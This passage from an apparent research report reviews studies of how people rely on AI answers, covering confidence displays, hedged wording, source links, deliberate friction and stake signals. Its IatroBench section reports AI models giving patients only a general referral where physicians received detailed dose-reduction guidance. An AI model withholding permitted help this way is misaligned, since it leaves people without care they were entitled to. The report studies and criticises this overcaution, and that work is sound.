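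A model's stated confidence can be far too high in mathematical research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. An audit found that 87 of these were clearly stated and still open. The model's average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine, or 10%. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the forecasts were very poor, with a calibration error of 0.513.

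The model still ranked the problems fairly well, with a discrimination of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with those 17, but would have been badly wrong to count on solving most of them.

Part of the model's overconfidence comes from how it chose the problems. It chose ones that looked easy, so many were bound to be harder than they looked. Nine successes are also too few to measure precisely how well its forecasts separated successes from failures, especially since some of the nine shared a proof method. Forecasting whether an attempt will succeed is a different task from judging a finished answer, though a user who gives an AI agent a long job may well want such a forecast.

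Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. The best results from 2026 are clearly better, but in all of these tests, researchers asked the models to give their confidence as a number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that found models hedge little in ordinary replies. It also cites a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when the situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious. If that holds for current chatbots, a frightened parent would be less likely than a calm one to get an explanation of the probabilities.

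### What people take "confidence" to mean

A good signal still has to mean the same thing to the reader as to the designer. For the interviews in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues showed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 some mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Take an answer marked "85% confident":

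- Some read it as an 85% chance that the answer was right.
- Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, which would mean that some of it was definitely wrong.
- Others thought it was the share of the answer that came from the cited source, which says nothing about whether the source is right.
- One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

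The last reading is the most dangerous, because users take a warning that 15 answers in 100 are wrong as a reason not to check any. Several people switched between readings within one interview. Most participants preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because they seemed more exact, though some objected that a percentage is vague without an explanation of how it was calculated.

The survey of 1,000 American AI users suggests that people rarely seek out information about a chatbot's confidence. Most wanted to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health, but asking for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People were more likely to search online or look at the chatbot's sources.

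In the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chat for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot was answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The screenshot had one of six designs:

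- no indicator
- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

People rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

The indicators had small effects on first impressions. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. They rated correct answers 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, so the marked confidence affected their ratings about as much as actual correctness did. Initial trust was highest with the plain confidence label and lowest with the percentage, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. In many comparisons, the indicators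 did no better than having none.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the design of the indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The design may still matter before people find out, which is when an indicator is meant to help. The finding is mainly a warning to companies that hope a well-designed label will protect their reputation when the answers are wrong.

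The experiment also couldn't show whether a confidence display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the displayed confidence was deliberately unrelated to whether the answer was right. Participants didn't have to act on the answers and couldn't look anything up, so the small effects may partly reflect how little they had to do.

Once people learned the truth, though, their trust fell further if they had seen high confidence, and it fell most after an error marked as high-confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of low confidence. That would protect trust in the display, but a display that regularly understates confidence also leads people to check answers that are right.

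People trusted the medical answers less than the others, whichever indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues think the indicators may also have worked less well for medicine, but their evidence is thin because the effect of showing high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. The lower trust in medical answers is better supported, and it fits the earlier evidence that people respond to stakes they recognise without getting much better at spotting errors.

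### Reliability cards and contrasting replies

Most chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same under every answer, so it is no better than chance (a discrimination of 0.5) for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Regular users already know that chatbots can make mistakes, and those surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked such vague wording. They preferred a direct instruction such as "double-check for accuracy", though they might not follow it.

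*Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 917 people, tested aids that go further than a notice. Some participants saw reliability cards and others saw contrasting replies. These aids helped people judge their performance on the task more accurately but didn't improve it.

Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations* recommends one form of contrasting replies, in which the AI writes one text supporting a claim and another opposing it. The reader sees something like the disagreement they might once have found between two websites. But the same model writes both texts equally fluently, so the reader still has to work out which is right. In Microsoft's example, the claim is true and the text opposing it contains a factual error. Microsoft warns that aids of this kind can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

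Better self-judgement is useful even if the score stays the same, because people who know they have probably made mistakes are more likely to ask for help. But knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them the right one. In the first section's model of checking, a worker who finds an error still has to redo the task and may fail. An experiment that offers no good way to redo the task will therefore show little gain, however well the warning works.

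Feeling surer about when to rely on AI is even weaker evidence. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a separate but similarly titled study of health questions, measured this feeling and notes that it doesn't show whether people chose well when to rely on AI.

### Hedged wording

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. According to a summary by Villavicencio and colleagues, the phrase reduced reliance on wrong answers, but an impersonal version like "there is uncertainty, but…" worked less well.

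This sensitivity to phrasing is awkward for designers. Two sentences with the same literal meaning had different effects, and people differ widely in the probability they attach to a phrase like "very confident". However, readers take in a hedge automatically as part of the answer, without having to look at a separate display.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested what happens when the wording of an AI's answers matches the model's actual confidence. UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) describes their experiments, which gave 301 people 40 questions each from a large test bank ranging from high-school to professional level. People generally overestimated the accuracy of the AI's answers and trusted longer answers more, but their judgement improved when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers calls the difference between a model's knowledge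 and people's estimate of it the "calibration gap". The "discrimination gap" concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

A hedge helps readers find errors only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. It therefore depends on one of the estimates described above and shares that estimate's weaknesses. Because readers prefer long answers, a model that explains its doubts at length might gain trust by doing so.

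### Highlighted words and reasoning steps

Users often ask to see which part of an answer is doubtful. "I wish this would highlight what part is a hallucination," wrote a participant in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of a tool that adds warnings to chatbot conversations. The warnings worked best when they named a specific problem and when an error would have been serious. Thirteen participants described at least one warning as false, irrelevant, inconsistent or overcautious, and thirteen found warnings excessive, badly timed or distracting.

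Experiments with highlighting have had mixed results. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that marking the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In an experiment by Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), which Warren and colleagues cite, colouring phrases by their factuality made answers easier to check and increased trust.

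Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail directly. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no confidence information, and each of the others saw one of these:

| What the display showed | How the researchers got the number | Effect compared with no display |
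|---|---|---|
| A red bar for the whole answer | The model stated its confidence | Less confidence in their own answers, no more agreement with the AI |
| A diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step | The model scored each step, and the researchers adjusted the scores | Less confidence in their own answers, no more agreement with the AI, and less checking of links and websites |
| Red shading on uncertain words | Token probabilities | More agreement with the AI |

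None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy. The shading was meant to alert people to errors, but it made them agree with the AI more often, perhaps because they took the unshaded words as confirmed. Token probabilities also tend to be low where a sentence could continue in several ways, so some of the shading must have marked harmless choices of wording.

The diagram's effect is more worrying because people seem to have examined its many details instead of looking outside the conversation. All the scores came from the model that had produced the wrong answers, so they were not an independent check. The three displays differed in picture, method and detail, so the level of detail may not be the only cause, but a designer would face the same combinations in a real product.

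Highlighting seems more promising when it marks what the user will need to change. Warren and colleagues cite *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment in which programmers finished faster when the tool highlighted the parts of AI-written code they were most likely to edit. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, an advantage that few readers of medical answers have.

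### Source links

Unlike every display discussed so far, a link to a source can take the reader to evidence the model did not write, so it is one of the few remedies that can expose errors the model states confidently.

Warren and colleagues report that *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that people who checked the linked sources were better at telling when they could rely on the AI, although some overreliance remained. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) analyzed cases where people made the right decision even though ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. When people had only the explanation, 40.7% of these decisions rested on noticing that it contradicted itself. When they also had passages retrieved from other texts, 63.5% rested on the passages. Users can't count on a wrong explanation contradicting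 itself, and a model that writes more consistently will produce fewer contradictions.

Links also make answers more convincing to people who don't open them. In the 2025 experiment, sources made people more confident in their answers and seemed to make the AI more credible. One of Warren's interviewees said that a link made it look as if the AI had done research. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support the claim or don't exist, and users find out only if they click. Several interviewees had come across such links, and one admitted that she probably wouldn't click if she was in a rush.

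Designers can lower *c* in the checking rule by making answers easier to check. Warren's interviewees preferred a panel that opened within the answer to a pop-up, and they liked seeing the exact passage that supported each claim. In other experiments, people engaged more with evidence presented inside the answer than with plain links. Quoting the passage also makes it harder for a citation to be vague, though the software should copy the text from the source rather than let the model retype it.

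### Seeing the reason for the doubt

Drivers could check the most successful car displays against their view of the road, but most AI displays give users nothing similar to check against. When the heartbeat in the simulated car sped up, drivers could look through the windscreen and see the fog. They learned from the display that the fog mattered to the car's sensors, and they could see from the view what to do about it. Drivers could also compare the shape that showed the gap to the car in front with the road.

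A reader who sees "60% confident" under a dose often has nothing to compare it with, and can't tell from the number alone why the model is uncertain. The drug may be rare, the leaflets may disagree about children under two, the question may have left out the child's weight, or the model may be poor at arithmetic. Each of these calls for a different response. If the weight is missing, for example, the reader could remove the doubt by supplying it in one more message.

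Warren's interviewees wanted to know what a confidence score was based on. Participants in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the AI's explanations mainly to check its answers, and wanted signs of certainty in them. But an explanation written by the model may keep people from looking elsewhere, as the reasoning diagram did. Reasons that the reader can confirm are more useful. For example, the interface could show side-by-side quotes from two leaflets that give different doses.

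Drivers can also see through the windscreen that something is wrong, such as thick fog, even if the heartbeat on the display stays at 50. A reader who sees "95% confident" beside a wrong dose will learn of the mistake only by consulting something other than the AI.

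## Deliberate friction before an answer is used

Deliberate friction, such as a required pause or question, can come with every answer, including wrong answers given with high confidence. A confidence display doesn't flag those errors because it relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. But friction on every answer requires extra time and effort from all users, even when the answer is right.

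### Six kinds of friction

The simplest kind of friction makes the user wait. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment on healthy eating in which some people saw a photo of a meal with a message that the AI was processing the image. The AI's suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. This artificial delay gave people time to form their own view.

Other people in the same experiment first had to choose, without help, an ingredient to remove and another to replace it. The AI's suggestion then appeared with an explanation, and they could keep their choice or change it. If the two answers differed, that was a cue that something might be wrong.

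A third kind of friction makes users ask for the AI's answer. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people multiple-choice questions and a button that revealed a language model's answer. On subjects where a person had beaten the model in a short quiz, the button first brought up a message showing the model's usual score out of ten and the person's own. People then had to confirm that they really wanted to see the answer by clicking again.

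Friction can also make users compare alternatives. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, describe systems that present arguments for opposing options, and others that show the most similar past cases for each option. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses could look through earlier patients with each one and judge which group the new patient resembles more. The paper offers no data on how well this works. It may still be worth trying because, according to *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the usual forms of friction still explain only the machine's own choice, which is little help to a user who suspects another option is better.

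Some designs make the user do some of the writing. One chatbot in Chen and Gero's *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) rejects any prompt shorter than 20 words and keeps its reply to about half the prompt's length.

The last kind of friction requires the user to explain a choice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), an AI wrote a plan for analysing product reviews, followed by a draft. Before giving a final verdict, the user had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed there. One person had skimmed the draft without knowing where to start checking. This task led them to notice that the plan relied on information the reviews didn't contain.

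### The meal experiment

Buçinca's team borrowed the idea of a *cognitive forcing function* from medicine, where it means a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think when making a decision, such as a checklist or a requirement to rule out a second diagnosis. The team suspected that people rarely study each AI explanation and instead form a general view of how good the AI is.

The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and swap it for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate in the photo and suggested removing something else.

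Some people had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in one version with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The rest had one of three forcing steps: waiting 30 seconds, answering first, or clicking to see the suggestion. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
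| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, the forcing steps made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with a forcing step. That gap may be due to chance, but it would explain why the overall scores were so close. If it is real, the forcing steps replaced some overreliance with underreliance, which is worthwhile only when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

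The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best. It also favoured friction because the photo stayed in view, and anyone who looked carefully could see the ingredient the AI had missed. A parent who looks at a wrong dose for 30 seconds has no such evidence on the screen.

#### Who disliked the friction and who benefited

People found the forcing designs more complex but liked them only slightly less, rating them 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.78 for the simpler AI designs. The difference was not significant. The more people liked and trusted the design they were using, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so user ratings would be a poor way to choose a design, as they were in the Iowa driving experiment.

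Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that a company that adds friction may also lose users to a smoother product. The small difference in ratings suggests that a mild step might not drive many people away, but the participants were paid and had no rival product to switch to. An employer can require its staff to take the extra step, whereas a company selling to the public has to persuade people to accept it.

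Buçinca's team suggests reserving the strongest friction for the few decisions it is most likely to improve. But if software picks those decisions by the AI's own uncertainty, it will skip the errors the AI makes confidently, and friction will lose its main advantage over a confidence display. Designers could instead scale friction to the stakes, though this requires a way to tell how high the stakes are.

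When the AI was wrong, forcing steps helped participants by similar amounts whether they were high or low in *need for cognition*, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The share who found the right ingredient to remove rose from 8% to 29% in the half of participants who scored higher on this measure, and from 9% to 26% in the lower half.

The halves differed more on a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement. The high half rose from 2% to 11% and the low half from 3% to 6%, but only the high half's gain was significant. That difference in significance alone doesn't show that the gains differed, so this is fairly weak evidence that friction benefits some people more than others. The high half also liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones, but the low half showed no such preference.

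### Mixed results since 2021

Forcing steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three different forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This result supports the worry about unequal benefit better than the meal experiment does. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some studies found forcing steps can make people follow automated advice more readily.

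The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues is closer to how people use AI at work. Its 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind the plan. Another had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

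The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed plans and the what-if group accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The paper's abstract says the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is true only compared with the what-if question.

After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group, although the unadjusted figures had put the assumptions group first. A result that reverses in this way is a poor basis for adding the assumptions question to a product. Most of the 12 people in a separate interview study nevertheless found the control version the least useful, because it gave them no help in deciding what to check.

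Collins's team had 100 people answer 60 questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. An extra click and a reminder made people ask for an AI model's answer less often, with no significant change in their accuracy. The reminder may have mattered more than the click, since it told people they were better at the subject than the model, which in effect made it a confidence display as well as friction.

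People in the friction group also asked for help with biology less often, even though nobody had done well enough in the quiz to get the extra step there. They rated the model's accuracy lower on all four subjects, so they may have generalised from the other three. Friction meant for one kind of question can therefore discourage people from using AI where it would help them. Collins and colleagues counted requests for help, which is a weaker test than counting the wrong answers people accept.

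In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some of them had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, so disagreeing with the AI took extra effort. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's errors.

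In many ordinary interfaces, accepting a suggestion takes one click, while rejecting it means typing a replacement or filling in a reason. A designer who wants people to report errors should let them flag a problem first, then fix it later or pass it to someone else.

In the same experiment, people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors did. Choosing suitable reviewers may therefore matter as much as designing the review screen.

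### Friction during a chatbot conversation

Most of the experiments so far put friction around a single decision, but Chen and Gero built it into every exchange with a chatbot. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power and space exploration. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six friction designs. The participants then tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

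All six designs increased workload, writing time and people's sense that the writing was their own. The effects on memory varied:

| What the user had to do | Rise in ownership (5-point scale) | Better recall? | Better at recognising own sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the chatbot's questions, because it gave no answers | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Write at least 20 words to get a reply half as long | 1.92 | Yes | No |
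| Work with one sentence per reply | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Slide a timer to see the reply for 15 seconds | 1.21 | Yes | No |
| Draft an answer before the chatbot replied | 1.04 | No | No |
| Hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 | Yes | No |

The increases are relative to the ordinary chatbot, which scored 2.00 for ownership. On a recall scale from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 when they wrote alone. The chatbot that only asked questions raised recall by 0.40, most of the difference between those two averages.

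Drafting an answer first improved memory surprisingly little. Chen and Gero suggest this is because the chatbot could still give people ready-to-use text once they had contributed an idea. The two designs that improved recognition as well as recall left people to assemble most of the paragraph themselves. This suggests that designers who want users to understand a text should keep them involved both before and after the AI replies.

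Productivity fell sharply. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the 20-word minimum. All six designs took longer on average than writing without AI, so someone who wanted that much involvement in a paragraph of 50 to 80 words would have saved time by writing it alone. The designs might do better on longer tasks, but a company would struggle to sell an assistant with these results.

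Some of the extra effort went into dealing with the obstacles themselves, which does not help users find errors. One participant padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach the 20-word minimum, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written. A third became preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" when replies kept disappearing behind the timer.

Questions from the chatbot helped people who hadn't yet formed an opinion, but they got in the way of a participant who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information.

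The study doesn't show whether friction helps people catch more AI errors. The topics called for opinions and needed no outside facts, and a person can feel strong ownership of a paragraph that contains a false claim. Each participant used each design for only one paragraph, which was too brief to show whether people would come to tolerate it or learn to click through it, as they do with repeated approval prompts.

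### The cost-benefit account

Forcing steps are based on the idea that people accept wrong answers because they don't stop to think. Another explanation, the cost-benefit account, is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. The maze experiments described in the first section support this second explanation. *AI Watchdog* summarises them as showing that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the maze alone.

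The checking rule shows what this means for friction. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, an error costs $50, and a check catches 80% of errors. The check is then worth $4. If it takes $6 of effort, a sensible user will skip it. Here is how three designs would change the result, again with invented figures:

| Design | Effort before the answer | Effort to check it | Worth checking? | Average total cost, including errors |
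|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | $0 | $6 | No | $5 |
| 30-second wait | $1 | $6 | No | $6 |
| User answers first | $5 | $1 | Yes | $7 |
| Source passage beside the answer | $0 | $1 | Yes | $2 |

The wait takes the same time whether or not the user then checks the answer, so it gives them no extra reason to check. Users who first answer the question themselves have done most of the checking in advance, because they then only have to compare two answers. This prevents most errors, but here the effort outweighs the benefit. Showing the source passage prevents just as many errors with much less effort.

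Friction does better when users underestimate the stakes. If an error would cost $500 but the user assumes $50, the average total cost is $50 with no friction and $16 when the user has to answer first. Showing the source passage instead lowers it to $11. In this example, making answers easier to verify gives a lower total cost than making them harder to accept, whether or not the user judges the stakes correctly.

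Other experiments suggest the same. *AI Watchdog* cites one in which people relied less on wrong answers when shown part of the AI's solution than when given no explanation, though they relied on them least when shown the complete solution. It also cites work in which people could check and steer an AI's data analysis more easily when the software split it into goals and assumptions they could edit. The emissions experiment is also consistent with this, since people corrected less when correcting took more effort.

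But the account doesn't explain everything. A bonus for good performance should have made checking more worthwhile in the emissions experiment, yet it had no consistent effect. In the meal experiment, waiting was not significantly less effective than answering first, although the table lists no benefit from waiting. People may have used the 30 seconds to study the photo, which would have been part of the check, but at home they might read their messages instead.

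Making answers easier to check also has limits, because users can't determine whether a business plan is sound by reading a source passage. Friction is more useful in such cases, especially if it directs people to evidence they would otherwise ignore.

#### When a required step is justified

A required step overrides the user's decision about whether to check, so it can be criticised as paternalistic. That criticism is fair in the $50 example, because the user is right to skip the check. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) describes one kind of friction as "saving me from myself". It helps people keep to goals they already have, as a waiting period does for someone trying not to buy on impulse. This justifies a required step only if the user shares the goal it serves.

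Letting users turn friction on and off avoids most of the problem. Several of Chen and Gero's participants wanted it on for studying or developing ideas and off for other work. ChatGPT has offered something similar since July 2025 with Study Mode, which takes users through a problem step by step. But people who don't realise they are at risk are unlikely to turn friction on.

A required step is easier to defend when an error would hurt someone other than the user. A parent may be happy to risk a bad dinner, but a wrong dose could hurt a toddler who hasn't agreed to the risk. The same applies when an employee's mistake would do far more harm to the employer or a customer than to the employee.

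### Questions before a driver takes over

Car makers have a similar reason to slow people down, because a driver who has been watching a film may take the wheel without knowing what is on the road. The takeover requests described earlier leave the driver only seconds to find out. But the need for a driver is often predictable well in advance, for example when an automated car is approaching roadworks or the end of a road approved for automated driving.

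In *Design friction in autonomous drive*, Bley, Eriksson and colleagues (2023) used this extra time to ask drivers questions. The car first told drivers that automated driving would end soon and asked them to move their seat into the driving position. The central screen then showed questions about their surroundings, such as the car's current speed or the number of lanes. Once they had answered, the car asked them to take over. Drivers who had been watching a talk on a phone had to complete three tasks, while those who had been looking out of the window had only one.

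Six people tried both versions in a simulator at Volvo Cars. All said they were calm and aware of their surroundings by the time they took control. This is weak evidence, because drivers are poor judges of their own situation awareness and nobody tried the takeover without the questions. One participant said the tasks had almost made them less aware, and another lost focus on the driving while trying to solve them. The designers had left out a countdown because people at an earlier workshop thought it would cause stress, but some participants found it stressful not to know how long they had.

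The extra time may have helped more than the questions. Bley and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took up to about 26 seconds to take control when they could choose their own moment, compared with at most 15 seconds when the car set the timing. Drivers who waited until they judged it safe kept their position in the lane about as well as in ordinary manual driving. A fair test of the questions would compare them with giving drivers the same amount of time without questions.

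The questions were about the road, but drivers had to look at the screen to read and answer them. Spoken questions and answers would let them keep their eyes on the traffic. An AI assistant has more freedom to ask questions that make its user look away from the screen, because the user can usually stop to do so. Asking a parent "Are you sure?" doesn't tell them what to check, but asking "What strength is printed on the bottle?" prompts them to look at the bottle, and they may find that the assistant assumed the wrong strength.

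## Showing users what is at stake

Designers have to find out what is at stake before they can decide where to add friction or when to warn users that an error would be serious. Asking a parent to read the strength off a medicine bottle is worth the trouble, but a similar question before every recipe would just annoy people.

### Why stakes are harder to estimate than error risk

Developers can estimate error risk from the model itself and check the estimates by grading a sample of answers. They cannot estimate the stakes from the model, because the stakes depend on what the user does with the answer. For example, a question about a dose may come from a student or from a parent treating a child.

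Estimates of the stakes are also harder to check than confidence scores, because a company rarely learns whether somebody followed an answer, let alone what happened afterwards. The stakes can change after the conversation ends. Someone might ask out of curiosity how much notice a tenant has to give, then rely on the old chat six months later to end a lease.

### Clues to the stakes

Software therefore has to infer the stakes from clues, all of which can mislead:

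| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Medicine, law and money matter more than films | A medical question may come from a student, while a question about cleaning a bathroom may come from someone about to mix bleach with acid |
| Stated purpose or role | A nurse on a ward has more at stake than a novelist | Most people don't give a purpose, and anyone can invent one |
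| Requested action | Paying, sending and deleting matter more than explaining | Users can act on a plain explanation somewhere the software can't see |
| Size | $20,000 matters more than $20 | $20 may be a person's food money for the week |
| Reversibility | A user can change a draft but can't recall a sent email | Restoring a deleted file doesn't help if the deadline has passed |
| People affected | A message to 5,000 customers matters more than a note to oneself | A message to one person can end a friendship, and the person at risk may never appear in the chat |

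The requested action is probably the most dependable clue to what is at stake, because the software has a record of it. When an AI agent is about to make a payment, the program handling the payment has the exact amount and the recipient. The stakes of advice are harder to judge, because the user acts on it elsewhere. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with an interest in such a result. Any such losses would have happened in bank and brokerage accounts that the chatbot's designers couldn't see.

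A user's stated role can affect the answer as well as the estimate of the stakes. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes IatroBench, a benchmark that presented 22 medical cases to five AI models, once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. The physician's version got more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a drug's dose, while a patient with the same problem received only a general referral. The cases involved people who couldn't get ordinary care or had already tried it, so the cautious reply left them without a next step. If software sets its caution by role, users have a reason to claim whichever role gets the fuller answer, which makes the stated role a less reliable clue to the stakes.

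The software could ask users about the stakes. The question "Is this for a real patient?" would distinguish the student from the parent. But answering takes time, so asking makes sense only where the stakes could plausibly be high. Users also don't always know the stakes. Someone who tells an agent to clear out an old folder may not know that a colleague still uses it.

Lowering the stakes is sometimes easier than displaying them. An email program that waits 30 seconds before sending gives the user a chance to take back a mistake, and the program doesn't have to judge which emails matter.

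### Whether people check more when more is at stake

People generally become more careful when they know an error would be serious, but the evidence that this helps them catch errors is much weaker.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) describes a study in which 40 people used a simulated car that could drive itself while they watched videos. One drive was sunny and uneventful. Another had heavy rain and four slight swerves, and the researchers told drivers that half their pay depended on how well they drove. In the second drive, people trusted the automation less, monitored the driving more and took manual control more often. The rain and swerves suggested that the car might fail, while the money raised the cost of failure, so the study can't separate the effect of error risk from that of stakes. Everyone also did the sunny drive first, so some of the change may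 have come from experience with the car.

High stakes can also discourage people from using good advice, even though such underreliance does the most harm in those situations. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found that people avoided using an algorithm more often for decisions described as having more serious consequences. Avoiding it made them less likely to succeed.

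In one of the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with money at stake asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for people with nothing at stake. They also got more answers right (17%, compared with 10%), since the AI was almost always wrong and using it less was bound to help. But they still did worse than people who had money at stake and no AI, who got 33% right.

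The timing of the reminder may have mattered. People were no more willing to say "I don't know" when the researchers explained the payments only once, at the start, but they became somewhat more willing when a reminder appeared before every question. The reminder may not explain the whole difference, because the second experiment also stopped asking people how confident they were, a question that may have encouraged guessing in the first experiment.

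The most worrying result comes from *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), an experiment that signalled the stakes on screen. In it, 52 people diagnosed a bone disease in invented creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images with an AI that was correct on 28 of them. Some participants read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. Others read that it was life-threatening and required invasive treatment, saw a warning on the screen, and stood to lose some or all of a £4.50 bonus if they scored below 90%.

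The high-stakes group spent longer on each decision when it had the AI's advice, but it was no more accurate and accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick with a right answer when the AI disagreed. Johnson writes in the abstract that the high-stakes group deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer, but according to the statistical model, extra time made almost no difference for them. Johnson suggests that people under pressure who can't confirm their own judgement may fall back on the AI's.

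The experiment was small, and both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so the warning and the money may not have made it feel more serious. Still, the result fits the checking rule. A stake signal gives people a reason to check by raising their estimate of the loss *L*, but it doesn't improve the chance *d* that the check will find the error. Johnson's participants could only look at the same picture for longer. In one of the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, people accepted none of the AI's wrong answers when the explanation made the mistakes obvious. A stake signal is therefore likely to work best alongside evidence the user can check.

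### Death counts on Texas road signs

In August 2012, the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) began showing the number of people killed on the state's roads that year on its electronic highway signs. A typical message read "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". TxDOT said it wanted to remind drivers that driving deserves their full attention. The message was a pure stake signal because it was true and vivid and included no instructions.

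The department showed the count for only one week a month, before a meeting of the Texas Transportation Commission. In *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, Hall and Madsen (2020) used this schedule to compare, for example, crashes on one stretch of road between 2 and 3 p.m. on the Thursday of the campaign week with crashes there at the same time on the month's other Thursdays. They adjusted for weather and holidays, and subtracted any difference between the same weeks in the two and a half years before the campaign.

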